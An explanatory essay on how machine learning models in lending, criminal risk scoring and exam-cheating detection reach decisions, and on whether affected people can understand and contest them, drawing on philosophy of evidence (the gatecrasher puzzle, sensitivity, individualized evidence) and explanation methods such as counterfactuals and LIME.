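# Can people understand and contest the decisions of machine learning systems?

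## How a statistical model reaches a decision, and what it takes to understand or contest one

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from records of past cases, whereas an ordinary program follows a rule that someone wrote. Banks use such software to decide on loans, employers to sift job applications, courts in parts of the United States to estimate whether a defendant will soon be arrested again, and armed forces to help select targets. Most of these systems are statistical models, which predict an unknown fact, such as whether a borrower will repay, from measured facts that went together with it in the past. Some systems make the decision themselves. Others, called decision support systems, recommend or rank options for a person who formally decides. In both cases somebody usually has to approve the result, check it or hear complaints about it, and computer scientists, philosophers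 and lawyers disagree about what that person needs in order to do this properly.

### From past records to a decision

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, but it can measure other things, such as income, debts and address. These measured inputs are called features. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes how they lead to a decision. The model uses the features to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay, and the lender compares this estimate with a cut-off, called the threshold, to get a yes or a no. A school that tries to detect cheating from a student's exam answers follows the same steps.

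Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, describes the textbook version of how a model learns this rule from old records. The bank collects data on former applicants (income, savings, profession, age, financial history) and on whether each repaid the loan. A learning algorithm gives every feature a weight, at first zero or a small random number. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and classifies the former applicant as low or high risk depending on whether the total passes the threshold. When classifications don't match the records, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, and it repeats this until further adjustment brings no useful improvement. Developers then try the finished model on test data, which are records not used in training. A model that does well on the training data but badly on the test data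 has overfitted: it has learned peculiarities of the old records, such as mislabelled entries, that do not recur among new applicants.

Suppose a bank ends up with this formula, and approves a loan at 50 or more:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income (thousand euros) − 0.4 × debt ratio (%) − 1 × default rate in the applicant's postcode (%)

The debt ratio is the applicant's debt as a percentage of income, and the postcode rate is the share of nearby borrowers who failed to repay. An applicant earning 40,000 euros, with a debt ratio of 20 and a postcode rate of 6, gets the following result.

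| Item | Applicant's value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 40 |
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | +0.5 | +20 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 20 | −0.4 | −8 |
| Default rate in postcode (%) | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| Score | | | 46 |

The bank refuses the loan. This example is untypical because anyone can check the sum by hand. A real model may have thousands of features and no formula of this kind, and the effect of one feature may depend on all the others. More income usually raises the chance of repayment, but as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, an exceptionally high income can go with volatile self-employment and so lower it. A model with enough data can learn this exception, along with thousands of other patterns that nobody specified.

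The weight of −1 on the postcode means that, in the bank's files, people from areas with more defaults defaulted more often than people with the same income and debt from areas with fewer. This is a correlation, which means that knowing an area's default rate helps to predict whether someone from that area will default. The rate would be a cause if changing it, and nothing else, would change whether that person defaults. It may predict this applicant's behaviour without influencing it, and much of the dispute is over whether that matters to the decision.

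### Whether the prediction is accurate

It is easy to confuse three questions about the refusal: whether the prediction behind it is accurate, whether a person can follow how it came about, and whether a person can dispute it. The loan formula may predict badly even though it is easy to follow, and a model with thousands of features may predict well even though nobody can follow it. An applicant who sees that the bank has recorded the wrong debt can dispute the refusal without understanding the weights.

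Developers estimate how often a model will err in use by measuring how often it errs on test data. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that this method works whether or not anyone can see inside the model, provided that the test set is large enough and the new cases resemble the old ones. Models often do very well in training and then fail in use because the population has changed or because they relied on an incidental feature of the data. Lenders also never learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid, so they have the least data on the applicants they are most inclined to refuse.

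How accurate a model can be expected to be depends on what it predicts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, research teams tried to predict life outcomes for children in a long-running American survey, and they did poorly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes the result as a warning that anyone planning policy around such predictions should expect low average accuracy and consistently bad predictions for large subgroups.

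Accuracy can be measured in more than one way. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, counting 5 and above as high risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9 per cent of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had high-risk scores. The makers replied that a given score went with roughly the same rate of rearrest in both groups, a property known as calibration. Both were right about the numbers. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were rearrested, and that when rearrest rates differ in this way, a calibrated score with one threshold for everybody produces a higher rate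 of false alarms in the group with more rearrests. This arithmetic does not depend on Long's further conclusion, which many people reject, that unequal false alarm rates are not in themselves unfair.

A model may also predict only a stand-in for what people want to know. Courts care about new crimes, but COMPAS has data only on arrests. Huang and Grote mention a health model whose developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. A model can predict the stand-in very accurately and still mislead people about what it stands in for.

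### What a threshold commits its owner to

Suppose that 85 of every 100 borrowers who scored 46 repaid their loans, and 90 of every 100 who scored 50. Even with no mistake in the calculation, a bank that refuses 100 applicants at 46 turns away 85 people who would have repaid. The bank accepted those wrong refusals when it set the threshold at 50, just as it accepted that one in ten of the people it approves at 50 will default. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the threshold as the control that trades one kind of error against the other. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the model is perfect.

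Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk makes value judgements unavoidable for scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates the argument with drug regulation. A regulator who wrongly accepts a drug as safe lets some people die of side effects, and one who wrongly rejects it lets others die untreated. How much proof the regulator should require depends on which mistake is worse, so the evidence alone cannot settle it.

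For a yes-or-no decision the dependence has an exact form. Let p be the probability that the applicant will repay. Count the cost of lending to someone who defaults as 1, and the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid as β. Approval then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and refusal an expected cost of βp. Approval is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this formula to donated kidneys, which a transplant service may either offer in the normal sequence or route outside it. Counting wrongful diversion as half as bad as wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence gives a threshold of two thirds. The bank's threshold of 50 points corresponds to a repayment probability of 0.9, so β is one ninth, which means the bank treats a default as nine times as bad as a lost good customer. If it treated a default as only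 four times as bad, the threshold would fall to 0.8, and the applicant with 46 points and an 85 per cent chance of repaying would get the loan, even though neither the applicant nor the model had changed.

Karaca describes the bank's choice as a trade-off between financial risk-taking and financial security, which are both the bank's values. The harm a refusal does to the applicant, perhaps the loss of a chance to buy a house, is included in β only if somebody decides to include it. Often nobody makes any such decision, because software commonly uses a probability of 0.5 as the cut-off. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this a convention with no clear principle behind it, well motivated only where the two errors do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified.

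Richard Jeffrey's 1956 answer to Rudner is still the main attempt to keep values out of the prediction. He argued that scientists should supply probabilities and let whoever has to act decide whether to accept a hypothesis. A doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey can use the same probability that the vaccine is free of live virus, but reasonably want different levels of assurance. On this view, the model supplies the 85 per cent and the bank makes the value judgement. This division helps anyone who wants to complain, because it separates a dispute about the estimate from a dispute about the policy.

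The threshold is the most visible place where somebody decides whose errors to tolerate, but it is probably not the only one. Heather Douglas argued that scientists make choices with foreseeable consequences long before they accept any conclusion, for example when they classify a doubtful tissue sample as benign or cancerous. Karaca finds the same in machine learning, where developers can build unequal error costs into the training, so that a cautious bank and a bold one get different weights from the same files. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, makes the corresponding case for crime prediction, where design trade-offs affect people's lives. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, is more sceptical of the general argument. He thinks some versions of it move too quickly, because many design choices have good reasons that concern only the search for truth, but he still concludes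 that putting those reasons into practice brings in other value judgements.

### Whether a person can follow it

A decision is intelligible to a person who can follow the reasons for it well enough to judge them. Opacity, the lack of this intelligibility, has several causes. Jenna Burrell, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three in her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*.

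One source of opacity Burrell identifies is secrecy. The bank may hide its formula from competitors, or from applicants who might game it. According to Long, COMPAS uses 137 features, of which the company says only six go into its pretrial predictions of reoffending, and a defendant cannot easily check this. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity. Another source is lack of technical training. Most people cannot read code or a table of coefficients, so publishing them would help only those who can, or who can find an expert to read them. The third source is the model's scale and form. A system with thousands of interacting features does not follow steps that resemble human reasoning, and even an expert with full access may be unable to trace why it scored one applicant at 46. Disclosure and education do not solve this problem, so researchers have developed separate explanation methods,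 whose merits are disputed.

What counts as understanding a decision also depends on who is asking. The overseer, who reviews the system's output, may be a loan officer with two hundred files to get through. The officer needs to know which files the model has probably got wrong, and needs the time and authority to change the result. The decision subject, here the loan applicant, has one case, knows it better than anyone, and needs to know what the bank has recorded, what counted against the application, and where to object. A chart of each feature's average importance may help the officer spot a faulty model but be useless to the applicant.

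*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that when a model's errors would do more harm, users should demand stricter checks of the model against the outside world and more transparency about its inferences. If that is right, a model used in deciding prison sentences may need to be more transparent than one that recommends films.

### Justifying a system, improving a result, contesting a decision

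People ask for explanations for at least three purposes, which Huang and Grote separate.

Justification concerns whether the bank may use the model at all. The relevant evidence is the model's error rate, how it treats different groups, and whether it is legitimate to consider a postcode. Ordinary applicants cannot assess a validation study, and Huang and Grote do not expect them to. Experts provide the public with assurance, and the developers and the institution bear the burden of proof.

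Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time, assuming the present one is correct. The applicant with 46 points could reach 50 by raising her income to 48,000 euros or cutting her debt ratio to 10. She and the bank want roughly the same thing here, since the bank would be glad to lend to someone whose finances had improved.

Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision as mistaken or wrongful after it is made, and to have it reviewed or reversed. Suppose the bank's file still includes a loan that the applicant has paid off, and her true debt ratio is 5. Her score should have been 52, so advice to earn more would be insulting. Huang and Grote describe a similar mortgage refusal, in which the debt ratio is wrong because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data. She might instead object that her neighbours' defaults shouldn't count against her. Without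 the six points for the postcode she would have passed, although a bank that dropped the feature would have to recalculate the other weights.

Here the applicant and the bank are opponents. The applicant has to find the error, but the bank holds the records and may prefer that no error come to light. Huang and Grote therefore argue that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review, while overturning the decision takes more. They confine their account to fully automated decisions because an officer who uses the score can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. The applicant would then have to find out what the officer did with the score as well as how it was produced.

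A refusal can also be mistaken in one sense and correct in another. Suppose an applicant is one of the 85 who scored 46 and would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call her refusal normatively incorrect, because the bank aims to lend to people who repay. If her features really do put her below the threshold, the same refusal is epistemically correct, because it follows from the risk the bank chose to run. In that case she can't successfully contest it by appealing to the bank's own rule. She needs either evidence about herself that the model never considered or an argument that the threshold is in the wrong place. The applicant with the paid-off loan has a simpler complaint, because her true features put her above the threshold.

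Five positions on what such people are owed, and on how to provide it, divide the literature:

- A correlation is not a reason, so a decision that rests on correlation alone lacks grounds that a person can weigh or dispute.
- Explanations produced after the fact can supply the missing grounds, even for an opaque model.
- Where the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can read from the start.
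- Tested reliability is enough, as it is for many medicines whose workings nobody fully understands.
- Contesting a decision depends on evidence and procedure, more than on insight into the model.

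## The view that a correlation is not a reason

The loan applicant with 46 points lost six because of her postcode. If the bank had told her she owed too much, she could have shown that it had the amount wrong or that she was about to pay off the debt. She can't respond to her neighbours' default rate in either way. The figure is correct, she had no part in producing it, and she can't prove she is an exception, because the bank never claimed the figure described her.

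Sceptics about statistical decisions conclude that the bank has given her no reason for the refusal. They think a reason must be something the person concerned can deny, or can accept and try to outweigh, and that a frequency among other people is neither. A more accurate estimate would not give her a reason, they argue, because even if exactly 15 in 100 applicants with her score default, the bank is still refusing her for what 15 strangers did. Disclosure would not give her one either, since she can already read the whole formula.

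American credit law allows lenders to give reasons of this sort. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to state "specific reasons" when they turn someone down. But under the official commentary, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", as Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. The regulator's sample form includes "length of residence" among the reasons a lender can tick, so an applicant can learn that this factor counted against her without learning why it should.

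### Rules nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas separate two complaints that people often treat as one. They call a model inscrutable when it is opaque because of its scale and form, as Burrell described. Their minimum test of understanding, taken from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in their head and work out which output follows from which inputs. This is easier when each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount, when raising an input always moves the output in the same direction, when the output changes without sudden jumps, and when there are few inputs. The bank's formula meets all four conditions.

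A model is non-intuitive when people can state its rule but can't sensibly explain why the rule should hold. Selbst and Barocas quote a real credit scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to one year and five months, and 27 points for one and a half years to three years and five months. The score did not return to 39 before seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system to show how complexity makes short explanations inadequate, but it illustrates non-intuitiveness equally well. The points are easy to look up, but hardly anyone could say why having moved in last month is better than having stayed for two years.

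A better description of an inscrutable model may make it understandable, but it doesn't help with a rule that people already understand and still find senseless. The sceptic's complaint is mostly about such rules, and Selbst and Barocas think people misdescribe it when they blame "mere correlation". The link between past and future missed payments is also a correlation, and few people mind when a bank uses it. On their account, people object to correlations that fit no familiar causal story. Using causes instead of correlations wouldn't satisfy them either, because the causes of human behaviour, which include mood, sleep and food, can be just as strange. An applicant might learn the true cause of defaults in her area and still not see it as a reason to refuse her a loan.

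The diagnosis is a problem for the sceptic, because plausible explanations are easy to invent. In one employer's data, workers who installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The chief analytics officer of the company involved explained that such people are informed consumers who make active choices. That may be true, but if the correlation had been the opposite, someone could have said that people who reject the default are restless.

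Some legal scholars would nevertheless have the law require an explanation of why a correlation holds. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that relies on musical taste, which correlates with both good work and membership of a group that discrimination law protects. If the employer can't explain why taste predicts performance, they would have courts presume that the model is really detecting group membership. Selbst and Barocas object that it may be detecting some unknown but legitimate trait. They add that a rule against unexplained correlations would exclude the unexpected patterns that people use machine learning to find. They would rather have developers document how they built the model, so that outsiders can judge those choices.

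Selbst and Barocas agree with the sceptic that accuracy alone doesn't settle whether a factor is fair to use. People want a sensible explanation of why the factor predicts the outcome because it helps them judge this. If that explanation is unreliable, they need another way to judge.

### Disputing how the model was built

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal scholar and philosopher Hildebrandt (2019) starts from the premise that people are "incomputable", meaning that anyone can compute the same person in several ways and get different results. People also form their identities partly by responding to how others address them. She doesn't reject machine learning, but argues that an institution that treats one computation as the truth about somebody can therefore narrow what that person is able to become, even if the computation is wrong, because others will act on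 it.

An applicant can be scored in several ways because developers have to choose a task, a measure of success and a set of training data. A bank might predict complete default or a single late payment, might measure its errors by the money lost or by the number of people misjudged, and might use records from two years or from twenty. Each choice could change the applicant's score. Even the labels that developers treat as correct, called the ground truth, are often open to dispute, since doctors disagree about diagnoses and people who answer surveys change their minds.

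Hildebrandt therefore calls for "agonistic" machine learning, a term she takes from a school of democratic theory that regards lasting disagreement as healthy. Companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to explore other ways of modelling the same person or event, and let the people affected take part in the design. The loan applicant could then dispute the bank's decision to compare her with her neighbours, even though she can't dispute their default rate. It remains unclear who would decide when two defensible models give different results for her.

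Hildebrandt also insists that explaining a decision doesn't justify it. A court can't defend a conviction by describing what led the judge to it, such as politics or breakfast. It has to cite legal grounds, and an algorithm's predictive accuracy is not one of them, even if everyone understands the algorithm. Her own example of credit shows that this principle protects borrowers less, because the law demands much better grounds for convicting people than for refusing to do business with them. A seller who refuses credit may be able to rely on freedom of contract, even if the system responded to something as trivial as the customer's date of birth or the time of day, so long as the refusal breaks no rule on discrimination or consumer protection.

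### The gatecrasher

Courts had trouble with bare statistics long before machine learning. In the best-known puzzle, from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organiser issued no tickets and has no witnesses, but sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. In a civil case the organiser has to show that the claim is more probable than not, and the probability that this man did not pay is 0.501. Yet almost everyone thinks he should not have to pay. The same argument would work against all 1,000 spectators, so the organiser would collect a second time from the 499 who had paid.

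A higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a version in which only ten of the thousand paid, so the probability of guilt is 0.99. Convicting on that figure alone still seems wrong, although convicting on an equally reliable video seems fine. They also compare two cases against a bus company. In one, a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time identifies the company's bus, and in the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness and typically reject the market share.

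### Thomson's answer: a causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, traces the difference to causation. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That proportion has no causal connection with the accident. Thomson describes three connections that would make the evidence "individualized". A witness may have seen a red taxi, in which case its colour caused the witness's belief. Red Cab may have given its drivers a drunken party that evening, which would help explain why one of them drove badly. Or a drunk driver may have crashed a red taxi a few streets further on, in which case the driver's drunkenness would explain both accidents.

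On this account, whether evidence is individualized does not depend on whether it contains numbers. If the racial composition of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, the statistics suggest that the firm intends to discriminate. That intention would explain both the statistics and the rejection of a particular applicant, so the statistics count as individualized evidence. In the real lawsuit behind the taxi example, the evidence included no statistics, only the fact that the defendant held the sole bus franchise on the street, and the court still found it insufficient.

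Thomson uses a lottery to explain why a causal link should matter. If Bert holds five of a hundred tickets, his friend Alfred can be 95 per cent sure that Bert will lose, but Alfred doesn't know it, and if he is right, he is merely lucky. A suitable causal link provides something closer to a guarantee. The more a person stands to lose by relying on a speaker's claim to know something, the surer the speaker should be of having such a guarantee.

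Under Thomson's test, the eight points that the loan applicant lost for her debt ratio rest on individualized evidence, because heavy debts help to cause default. The six points she lost for her postcode do so only if her neighbours' defaults would contribute to hers, or if they share a cause with hers, such as the closure of a factory where they all work. The bank's files show the correlation but not whether either condition holds. The test therefore gives a principled way to distinguish her debts from her neighbours' defaults, but applying it takes causal knowledge that the model doesn't contain. A sceptic who accepts the test must also admit that some correlations provide reasons.

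### Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's answer: sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues rely instead on what philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who checks a lottery ticket against the newspaper has a sensitive belief that it lost, because the paper would probably have printed the ticket's number if it had won. A belief based only on the odds is not sensitive, since the person would hold it even if the ticket had won. In the same way, a court that relies on the proportion of gatecrashers would find against a spectator even if he had paid.

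Cohen's own numbers fit this answer imperfectly. If one more person had paid, the total would have been 500 of the 1,000, and the evidence would have been exactly balanced. In the version with ten payers, one more payer reduces the probability of non-payment only from 0.990 to 0.989, and the finding stays the same.

Suppose a school's software flags students for cheating at 70 points. It gives 60 points for sharing several unusual wrong answers with the student at the next desk, and 20 for belonging to a class with a history of cheating. A student who copied gets both, for a total of 80. If she hadn't copied, she would probably not have shared those answers and would have scored only 20, so the flag is sensitive. If the class alone were worth 70 points, the software would have flagged her whether or not she copied, and the flag would not be sensitive. The sensitivity test applies to the whole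 result, so a score can pass even if it includes something as impersonal as the student's class. Thomson's test applies to each piece of evidence separately, and it would exclude the points for the class in both versions unless being in that class had a causal link to this student's conduct.

The school can't establish sensitivity just by changing the answers and running the software again. That shows how the score depends on the answers, but not whether an honest student would have answered differently.

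The objection from sensitivity is harder to apply to the loan. Most applicants with 46 points would repay, but the bank doesn't have to believe that any particular applicant will default. As on Richard Jeffrey's view of science, it can accept a probability and act on it without drawing a conclusion about the person. The objection therefore has most force when an institution treats a score as a finding about what somebody did.

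Enoch and colleagues themselves doubt that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children, one that convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge and another that is less respectable philosophically but convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism. They argue that statistics deserve suspicion because of the incentives they create, extending an argument the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about evidence of bad character. If 98 per cent of the crowd got in without paying and courts convict on that basis, a man standing outside the stadium can expect to be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him almost no motive to buy one.

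The incentive argument also distinguishes the applicant's debts from her postcode, because she can improve her score by borrowing less but can't change who her neighbours are without moving house. Its proponents accept, however, that where the incentives are missing or other benefits outweigh them, there is no practical reason to trust statistics less than other evidence of equal strength. They add that using statistics raises no suspicion in some decisions about allocating resources or taking precautions. Lending is arguably closer to those decisions than to a trial.

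### What probability alone can show

Both answers appeal to something beyond probability, either causes or what would have happened otherwise. Roush argues in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* that the puzzle can be stated within probability theory. On this view, the question is whether a court should consider only the probability of guilt given the evidence, or also the likelihoods, which are the probability of the evidence if the person is guilty and its probability if the person is innocent.

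In the gatecrasher case, payers and gatecrashers are both certain to be found in the seats, so the two likelihoods are equal and the man's presence is no evidence of whether he paid. By contrast, a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time about buses of either kind names the company with probability 0.7 if the bus was its own and 0.3 if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3.

A postcode is more like the witness here. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, and that 40 of those 100 lived in areas with many defaults, compared with 180 of the 900 who repaid. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 to 0.2, or 2. Of the 220 borrowers from such areas, 40 defaulted, which is 18 per cent, against 10 per cent of borrowers overall. The postcode therefore helps to tell defaulters from others, as a useful feature must, alone or in combination. The gatecrasher is a poor model of a machine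 learning score in this respect, because the court knows nothing about him except that he was there. The sceptic can still reply that the ratio compares two groups of past borrowers and would have been 2 whatever this applicant had done with her money.

### Schauer's reply: all evidence generalises

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects the contrast between statistical and individual evidence. His book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends generalising about groups in many settings where people find it offensive. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* introduces the book with dog owners' complaint that bans on pit bull terriers are "canine racism". According to a Humane Society report, pit bulls caused 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987, although they made up about 1 per cent of American dogs. Very few pit bulls kill anyone, but a generalisation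 that is false of nearly every member of a group can still reflect a real difference in risk.

The evidence that sceptics prefer also depends on generalisations about other people or other occasions. A court believes the witness who saw a red taxi because people in similar conditions usually get colours right. Enoch and colleagues concede that their own witness is fallible in this way, and that about thirty of every hundred buses the witness attributes to the company will belong to someone else. The drunken party counts against Red Cab because drivers who have been drinking tend to have accidents. Even the applicant's own record of repayment is informative only because people's later conduct usually resembles their earlier conduct. Without such generalisations, no evidence would support any conclusion about anybody.

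Human decisions rely on generalisations too. A loan officer who meets the applicant may approve her because she arrived on time with her papers in order. The officer is relying on the belief that punctual people repay, which perhaps nobody has checked and which a colleague may not share. The bank's formula at least lists its generalisations, with a weight for each, so someone can test them. If human reasoning is also opaque, as defenders of tested models argue, an applicant who insists on individual judgement may lose the chance to see which generalisations are applied to her.

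Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, raises a separate objection to the gatecrasher puzzle. He argues that real litigation begins with a particular alleged act, rather than with a person and a search for something they may have done. If that is right, the puzzle is a poor guide to what courts do, but it may be a better guide to risk scores, many of which begin with a person. COMPAS, for example, estimates a defendant's chance of a future arrest without specifying a crime.

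### What the sceptic can concede

The sceptic can accept that all evidence generalises and still make a narrower objection. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) agrees with Schauer that no evidence singles out one person with certainty, but argues that fitting the profile of a typical offender is not evidence of guilt at all, because the profile is not specific to the case. In the student's case, a generalisation about how often honest students share unusual mistakes connects her with something that happened in the examination room, whereas a generalisation about her class would apply to her equally if she had stayed at home.

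Anyone who concedes this much can no longer claim that a correlation is never a reason, but can still object to particular features and particular uses of them. The objection is strongest when officials treat a score as a finding that someone has cheated, has claimed benefits dishonestly or, as critics of targeting software fear, is a combatant, and when the features behind the score would have been the same if the person were innocent. That person then has nothing to rebut, however accurate the system is on average.

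This view is weaker against a lender, who accuses nobody and has to generalise. The applicant with 46 points can fairly complain that the bank deducted six points for her neighbours' conduct when it could have asked for her record of paying rent, but not that it generalised about her at all. A rent record also predicts default only through a correlation, but it concerns what she did, and she can produce receipts if the landlord has got it wrong.

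## The view that explanations after the fact supply the missing grounds

The loan applicant can answer the bank with rent receipts or a corrected debt record only if she knows that her rent or her debts counted. Many computer scientists think she can learn this without understanding the model. After the decision, the bank runs a separate program that tries different inputs on the model, records the outputs and produces a short account of what mattered. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. If the method works, the bank can keep an opaque model, with whatever extra accuracy that brings, and still give each applicant something specific to check.

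### The moral case for explanations

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) describes an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them and showing that a decision was mistaken. Her example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can do none of these things during a year of criminal proceedings and dies at the end without learning the charge. The loan applicant has the same interest on a smaller scale. She may want to argue that lenders shouldn't use postcodes, find out how to qualify, or have an error corrected.

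Vredenburgh argues that an interest grounds a right if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, no alternative protects it as well, and the burden of protecting it is tolerable. She thinks the interest in informed self-advocacy is weighty enough in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can realistically avoid. An opaque bureaucracy threatens this interest as much as an opaque algorithm does.

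Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of wrongdoing. Her example is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that applicants with the same information but no lawyer in the family would have complained, because someone who doesn't know why an employer considers a trait relevant can't easily tell whether using it is objectionable.

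Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to state the rule they apply, the main reasons for it, and what people generally need to do to get a good result. She thinks the rule can be simplified if the model is complicated. The Australian government, for example, used software that looked for benefit fraud by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly over the fortnights. Anyone who had earned the whole amount in a few months seemed to have had an income while out of work, and could be wrongly told to repay benefits. Once campaigners publicised this method, claimants could correct such mistakes without knowing how the software had processed their own files. She would also provide free experts, much like welfare caseworkers, since few people have the time or training to use an explanation on their own.

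Her argument only partly supports the post-hoc position. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply. She adds that an explanation is of little use without a way to appeal.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their objection could apply to Behm's case, where a regulator that tested the questionnaire for bias could have protected every applicant, including those who never complained. But the test would not have told a rejected applicant how to qualify for the next job, which is one of the things Vredenburgh thinks people need to know.

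### Counterfactual explanations

A much cheaper kind of explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation states which different inputs would have produced a different result if all other inputs had stayed the same. The applicant with 46 points needed four more, so the bank could truthfully tell her any of the following:

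- With an income of 48,000 euros instead of 40,000, she would have got the loan.
- With a debt ratio of 10 instead of 20, she would have got the loan.
- With a default rate of 2 per cent in her postcode instead of 6, she would have got the loan.

With an opaque model, nobody can read these changes off a formula, so a computer has to search for them. It leaves the model as it is and looks for a new set of inputs x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

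λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's real inputs, f(x′) for the score the model gives the altered ones, and y′ for the score she needs. The computer increases λ until the altered score is close enough to y′. The last term measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between a person's value and the median.

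Suppose this deviation is 10 for income, 8 for the debt ratio and 1 for the postcode rate. The three changes then have distances of 8/10 = 0.8, 10/8 = 1.25 and 4/1 = 4, so the search returns the change in income. For the same applicant and model in a town where incomes differ less, with a deviation of 5, the change in income would have a distance of 1.6 and the search would return the change in the debt ratio.

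Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the first-year grades of American law students from race, earlier grades and the score on the law school entrance test. For one black student with a test score of 28, the search found that the predicted grade would have been average if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. Nobody needs to understand the network's 941 weights to see that race affected this prediction. But a counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't show that race made no difference. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers measured distance. When they did not adjust for the different scales of the features, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and −1.6 for one who had 3.7.

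Wachter and colleagues claim that counterfactuals help people to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one later. Their argument about contesting depends on a gap in European data protection law. People have the right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, but an institution may hold tens of thousands of records and need not say which ones influenced a decision. Given a counterfactual about the debt ratio, the applicant with the paid-off loan would know to check the debt records.

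A counterfactual is a less dependable guide to future behaviour, because real changes rarely come one at a time. If the applicant's income rises and her debts stay the same, her debt ratio falls too, so an income of about 46,000 euros is already enough. Advice can also go out of date. König, Fokkema and colleagues (*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, 2025) point out that when many applicants follow the same advice, the population changes, and a model retrained on the new data may no longer accept people who followed it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a certain period.

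Counterfactual explanations draw on the notion of sensitivity that Enoch and colleagues applied to courts, but they show only how the output depends on the inputs. A lender who trusts people because they are Capricorns could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a different birthday. The explanation can therefore give her a fact to check, but it can't show that this fact was a good reason for the decision.

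### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposes another method, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which approximates the model with a simple formula that has to work only for cases close to the one being explained. LIME creates many variants of the case, gets the model's output for each, and weights each variant by its closeness to the original. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of features, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the formula's outputs and the model's.

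For the loan, the program might raise the income to 44 thousand euros, lower the debt ratio to 15, or lower the postcode rate to 4. Each variant scores 48, two points more than the applicant. The fitted formula therefore gives +0.5 points per thousand euros of income, −0.4 per point of debt ratio and −1 per point of postcode rate. These match the bank's own weights because its formula is already linear.

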